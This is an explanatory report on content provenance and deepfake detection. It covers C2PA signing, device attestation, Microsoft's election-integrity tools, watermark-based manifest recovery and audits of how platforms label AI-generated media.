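Google's Pixel 10 phone, also from 2025, has a system much like the hypothetical camera's, which Lynch and Hanna (2025) describe in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. The phone builds a chain of trust from the moment it starts, using DICE among other technologies. Before Google issues a signing certificate, its servers check that the phone is genuine, that it started a certified version of Android, and that the request came from an approved app. They also check how recently the phone received security updates, and that it created the private key inside its Titan M2 security chip, which resists attempts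 to extract keys.

This description comes from Google, which acknowledges that the whole system depends on up-to-date apps and operating systems. Google makes the phone and the camera app and issues the certificates, so a viewer has to trust one company at every stage. But checking for updates before issuing a certificate gives the phone an advantage over a camera that keeps one certificate for a long time. If researchers find a flaw in an old version of Android, Google can refuse new certificates to phones that still run it.

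### Revocation, trust lists and security levels

Revocation works best when a key's owner knows when it was stolen. A C2PA manifest can carry a signed time-stamp from a separate service, so checking software could in principle accept signatures made before the theft and reject later ones. The Nikon flaw, however, had been in the firmware since the feature's release, so there was no earlier period in which signatures were safe. Nikon told customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their existing images as proof of provenance, so honest photographers lost their proof too.

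A trust list is a list of certificate authorities whose certificates the checking software accepts. C2PA introduced an official list in version 2.0 of its standard in January 2024. According to a white paper from C2PA (2025), any certificate authority that meets the published requirements can now join. The list helps keep out an attacker who creates a certificate in the BBC's name, provided the listed authorities check identities properly. It does not protect against a genuine certificate on a hacked device until someone reports the problem.

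C2PA's conformance programme, which started in 2025, shows how well a product protects its signing. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* lists two assurance levels, with level 2 offering more confidence that a product signs only what it should. The certificate authority writes the level into each signing certificate, where checking software can read it. A product's design sets its maximum level, but an individual device may receive a lower one. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

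Young and colleagues say in one place that the programme "now defines and enforces" security levels with version 2.3 of the standard, and in another that some levels are still to come. Both can be true, since two levels exist and Google says it is helping C2PA to define higher ones. A bigger problem, according to the study, is that nobody has settled how to show these levels to viewers. One platform might display the level, another might hide weakly protected manifests, and a third might show every valid signature in the same way, whatever its level.

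Even a clearly displayed level would not reveal a flaw that nobody has found, because it only describes a product's protections. The levels are still useful because they make a signature from an ordinary PC count for less than one from a well-protected phone. Young and colleagues expect that, without this distinction, misleading manifests from personal devices would damage the reputation of cloud signing too.

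### Recording offline or anonymously

Someone filming police violence may have no internet connection and may be in danger if the recording reveals who made it. Young and colleagues acknowledge that online signing, the most secure kind, is neither possible nor desirable in many high-risk situations. They call for secure on-device signing that people can use where internet access is unreliable.

Signing certificates expire, so a photograph needs a trusted time-stamp to show that the phone signed it while the certificate was valid. Phones normally get the time-stamp from an online service, but the Pixel 10 can create one offline using a secure clock separate from the one the user can change. Lynch and Hanna note that this clock works only as long as the phone stays on, so a photographer whose battery dies in a remote place might be unable to create time-stamps until the phone reconnects.

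Attestation can also protect anonymity, because a certificate can identify a type of device and an app without naming a person. Evidence that an unmodified camera app took the picture is useful even when the photographer is a stranger, which partly makes up for AMP's reliance on reputation.

An anonymous key can still reveal its owner if it signs one photograph posted under the owner's real name and another posted in secret. Google uses each key and certificate for only one image so that outsiders cannot link two photographs by their keys. Its servers authenticate the phone without a user account. Lynch and Hanna say that the servers don't log internet addresses or similar information that could tie a certificate to a person, but users have to trust Google on this.

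This privacy may make revocation harder. If Google discovered that someone had hacked a phone and signed a hundred fakes, it could stop issuing certificates to that phone. But if it had kept no record connecting the phone's earlier certificates, it would have no simple way to revoke the ones used for the fakes without also revoking honest users' certificates. A company could keep such records under strict controls, but a government could then demand them.

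Requiring secure hardware also excludes some people. Google's checks require a certified version of Android, so someone who installs an uncertified one for privacy would presumably fail them, as would anyone whose phone lacks the necessary chips. Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools still show valid provenance from offline devices, but include some way to keep viewers from relying on it too much when the security level is low. A platform that hid every low-security manifest would block some forgeries, but it would also hide the signature on a genuine video from a witness with an old phone.

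## Microsoft's use of provenance and detection against election disinformation

Microsoft has promoted provenance and detection together in its election work. In September 2020, two months before the US presidential election, it announced a deepfake detector and a provenance tool in the same blog post. Both were part of its Defending Democracy Program, which also covered voting software and account security for campaigns.

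### Two tools for the 2020 election

The detector, Video Authenticator, estimated the percentage chance that someone had used AI to manipulate a photo or video. For video, it could update the estimate with each frame as the clip played. It worked by detecting the boundary where a deepfake blends into the original picture, and slight fading that the eye might miss. An image generated from scratch has no such boundary, so that clue worked mainly against altered faces. Microsoft did not release the detector to the public, and news outlets and campaigns could get it only through Reality Defender 2020, an AI Foundation initiative that was to guide them on the detector's limitations.

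The provenance tool let publishers add hashes and certificates to their media through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Reader software, such as a browser extension, would then check them. Microsoft said this technology would power Project Origin.

Microsoft's reasons closely match the forecast in the AMP paper. Microsoft called it "inevitable" that deepfakes would beat conventional detection, because the AI that generates them can keep learning, but it expected detectors to be useful in the short run, including in the coming election. It also pointed out that every detector has a failure rate, so some fakes will get through. This point has held up better than the forecast, since it holds even if detectors keep pace with generators.

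The post credits the provenance tool to Microsoft Research and Azure. Microsoft's project page for AMP mentions threats to democracies, but England does not appear to have commented publicly on elections on his own. The election policy is the company's, and nothing suggests that he set it.

### Signing tools for campaigns in 2024

In February 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced an industry accord on election deepfakes, according to Microsoft's list of posts on the subject. The companies that signed it in Munich pledged to fight deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. Microsoft's contribution included its Content Integrity tools, which grew out of a prototype that Ukrainian photographers had used to authenticate pictures of damaged cultural sites.

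In a 2024 reply to Senator Mark Warner, who had asked companies how they were carrying out the accord, Microsoft said it was piloting the signing tool with US and EU campaigns, election authorities and selected news organisations. It also said it added Content Credentials to all images from its most popular consumer image generators. By May it had opened the tools to every campaign and news organisation in the EU, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the deepfake challenge ahead of the European elections* (2024).

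A campaign would upload an authentic photo, video or recording through a private website or mobile app, which attached the credentials. Voters could check the file on a public website. Microsoft acknowledged in a post quoted by Neowin that credentials "alone are not a panacea".

The tools apply AMP's approach to politics, with the candidate as the publisher. They let a candidate prove that a video came from the campaign, but not that an embarrassing clip is fake. The clip would have no campaign signature whether it was real or fake, because no campaign would sign genuine footage that hurt its own candidate.

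For those cases, Microsoft set up a site where candidates could report deepfakes on LinkedIn, Xbox and its other consumer services. Its 2024 elections page also promoted the detection group TrueMedia.org alongside help with protecting authentic content, so Microsoft was still backing both detection and provenance four years after Video Authenticator.

There seems to be no public data on how many voters checked a campaign's credentials or whether doing so changed anyone's mind. In *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, a Microsoft feature from October 2024, Ho writes only that "several" political, elections and media organisations were using the tools.

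### The 2026 midterms

Microsoft kept the policy after 2024. In *Canada is Heading into a Federal Election* (2025), it wrote that candidates should be able to show when content comes from their campaign and should have recourse when someone uses AI to distort their likeness. In mid-2026 it was still offering to help campaigns "protect the authenticity of their own content and images" (*Navigating campaigns in the era of AI*).

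It is unclear what, if anything, Microsoft added for the US midterms of November 2026. MeriTalk reported that the company was one of 17 that received letters from Warner in March. Warner (2026) asked AI companies to attach credentials to generated media and to share their detection methods with platforms and news organisations. He asked platforms to screen uploads for credentials and watermarks, to use detectors on media that had neither, and to help candidates sign their own posts. His requests are close to Microsoft's stated policy, which also combines provenance with detection.

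Two weeks before the vote, Warner wrote to 25 large technology companies, accusing them of breaking their promise to remove or clearly label AI-generated election fakes. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises* that he told reporters, "They have hugely failed at this." Warner is a politician and was judging the whole industry, so his statement is weak evidence of Microsoft's own record.

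Voters who wanted to check a suspicious picture had few reliable tools. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, ran between February and August. Most of the popular chatbots it tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Purpose-built detectors also did badly. In August, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

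### Recovering a manifest with a watermark

The 2026 study gives Microsoft's current technical position. Young and colleagues recommend that AI companies sign a manifest in a secure cloud service and link it to a watermark. If someone removes the manifest, checking software can use the watermark to find a stored copy.

The study imagines software that looks for a manifest, then for a watermark, and then for a fingerprint (the "soft hash" that survives small changes). It lists 60 combinations of results from these checks, allowing for attacks and errors. Only 20 give high confidence that the file is the one the signer released and that the signer's statements about it are unchanged. Young and colleagues reach those 20 by two routes:

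1. **Attached manifest:** The file has a manifest with a valid signature from a trusted signer, and the hash in it matches the file. This accounts for 16 combinations, because the watermark and fingerprint results no longer matter.
2. **Recovered manifest:** The attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does match the file. This accounts for the other four.

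Some combinations are far more common than others, so the figure of 20 out of 60 does not mean that a third of files would pass. Most files today have no manifest, watermark or fingerprint on record.

Both routes need an exact hash match, which greatly limits the second one. The table shows what could happen to a campaign picture that started with a signed manifest and a watermark.

| What happens to the picture | Attached manifest | Watermark | Confidence |
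|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Matches | Not needed | High |
| Someone removes the manifest only | Missing | Leads to a matching manifest | High |
| Someone swaps in another file's manifest | Does not match | Leads to a matching manifest | High |
| A platform removes the manifest and recompresses the picture | Missing | Leads to a manifest that does not match | Low |
| Someone crops and edits it until the watermark is lost | Missing | Not found | Lowest or none |

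The hash check also protects against forged watermarks. If an attacker copies the watermark from a genuine campaign photo onto a fake, the software finds the genuine photo's manifest, but the hash doesn't match the fake.

Social media platforms commonly recompress files, after which the watermark still leads to the right manifest but not with high confidence. Young and colleagues advise public checking tools to consider showing only high-confidence results, so a voter might see nothing. An investigator with access to the weaker result could still retrieve the original and compare it with the recompressed copy. Platforms could solve much of this problem by signing a new manifest whenever they change a file, which the study suggests they explore. England and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AMP in 2020.

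### When an accurate manifest produces a misleading label

A platform can summarise a manifest badly even when confidence in the manifest is high. Young and colleagues describe an attack that uses a real photograph and a valid signature.

Suppose a candidate's photographer takes a genuine picture of a large rally. An opponent uploads it to an AI editor and erases a paper cup. The editor correctly signs the new version as a photograph partly modified with AI, and adds a watermark. The opponent posts it on a platform that reads only the watermark and so labels the picture "AI-generated". The opponent cites the label as proof that the candidate faked the crowd.

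The manifest in this example is accurate and nobody has forged anything, but the label doesn't distinguish removing a cup from inventing a crowd. A campaign could cause this problem itself, because some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising it.

Young and colleagues propose that checking tools show where the edits are and, when possible, a thumbnail of the original. If a cup had been edited out of an image of a crowd, voters could see a box around the spot where it had been and see that the crowd was the same in both versions. They also want platforms to let users download the full manifest, since a busy feed may have no room for these details.

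This would work well for the cup, but a small edit, such as changing one word on a placard, can also change a picture's meaning. The viewer still has to judge whether the change matters. The thumbnail also shows only the picture uploaded to the editor, which could itself be a fake. The campaign's signature on the original would be much stronger evidence, so the attack gives candidates a good reason to use Microsoft's signing tools.

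### Platforms that remove or hide the record

These remedies depend on platforms keeping and displaying the manifest. In a Washington Post test of a video with Content Credentials, no platform kept the credentials or let users see them, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to find it.

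Young and colleagues posted an AI-generated image with Content Credentials on several platforms. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, displayed the credentials icon automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the poster chose to add it. Someone who wants to deceive viewers can leave that label off.

Indicator has run two larger audits. In the first, from October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. MIT Technology Review cited this audit in its article "Microsoft has a new plan to prove what's real and what's AI online".

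For a second test, in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

The audits fairly test the promise to label AI content, but they are less direct evidence about England's proposal, which depends on platforms showing who signed genuine media. The Post's finding that credentials disappeared altogether is more worrying for his proposal, although it comes from a single video.

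Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". This is plausible given their commercial incentives, since platforms pay to build and maintain labels and may lose attention if the labels make people scroll past popular posts, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Farid also has a commercial interest in the subject, as he co-founded a company that sells deepfake detection.

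Incentives don't explain every failure. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images from Meta's AI generator because they did not read the type of metadata it used, according to IPTC, the media standards body behind that metadata. Reading this metadata would raise the platforms' scores in an audit, but the metadata has no cryptographic protection, so anyone can add, change or delete it. A platform that trusted it could label a candidate's real photograph as AI-generated.

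Microsoft influences two parts of this system because it makes image generators and owns LinkedIn. But when the study came out, Microsoft had not committed to following the study's recommendations across its own products, according to the MIT Technology Review article quoted by HIFA (2026), a health-information forum. LinkedIn's 67% tied for the best result in March 2026, but it still missed a third of the AI content.

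California's AI Transparency Act may change the incentives. According to Young and colleagues, it will require large platforms from January 2027 to detect standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. The researchers worry that the law's wording could also lead platforms to display manipulated, insecure metadata.

### How much election deception uses deepfakes

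Even perfect labelling would help only with deception that involves images, sound or video. In its 2020 announcement, Microsoft cited research led by Jacob Shapiro at Princeton, which counted 96 foreign influence campaigns against 30 countries between 2013 and 2019. Of these, 74% distorted verifiable facts and 86% amplified existing content. Convincing deepfakes were rare or unavailable for most of that period, so the campaigns didn't need them.

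Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 US election cycle. Someone used a cloned voice to impersonate President Biden in automated calls before the New Hampshire primary, and Russian actors used manipulated media against a vice-presidential candidate. Warner, who wants stricter safeguards, nevertheless wrote in March 2026 that these efforts had largely failed to affect the elections. Biometric Update's *Deepfake threat still stirring concern about election integrity* likewise reported little disruption from deepfakes as of October 2024.

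The R Street Institute, a think tank, credits the public's scepticism for the fakes' limited effect. That is possible, but the fakes may also have been unconvincing or reached few undecided voters. Provenance also doesn't cover phone calls like the Biden ones, because a person who answers the phone has no file to check.

Reliable figures for 2026 are harder to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The count does not separate AI-generated material from simple edits, false captions or plain text. The closest substitute is the study of X by Chrysidis and colleagues, who found that most of the misleading image and video posts they examined used authentic footage in a false context. Their sample covers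 all subjects, so the share for elections could differ.

Signed dates can expose some false captions, but neither provenance nor detection can do much about written falsehoods. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and fabricate almost 100 news stories. Legitimate outlets published some of the stories, and if those outlets had signed their articles, the signatures would have been valid.
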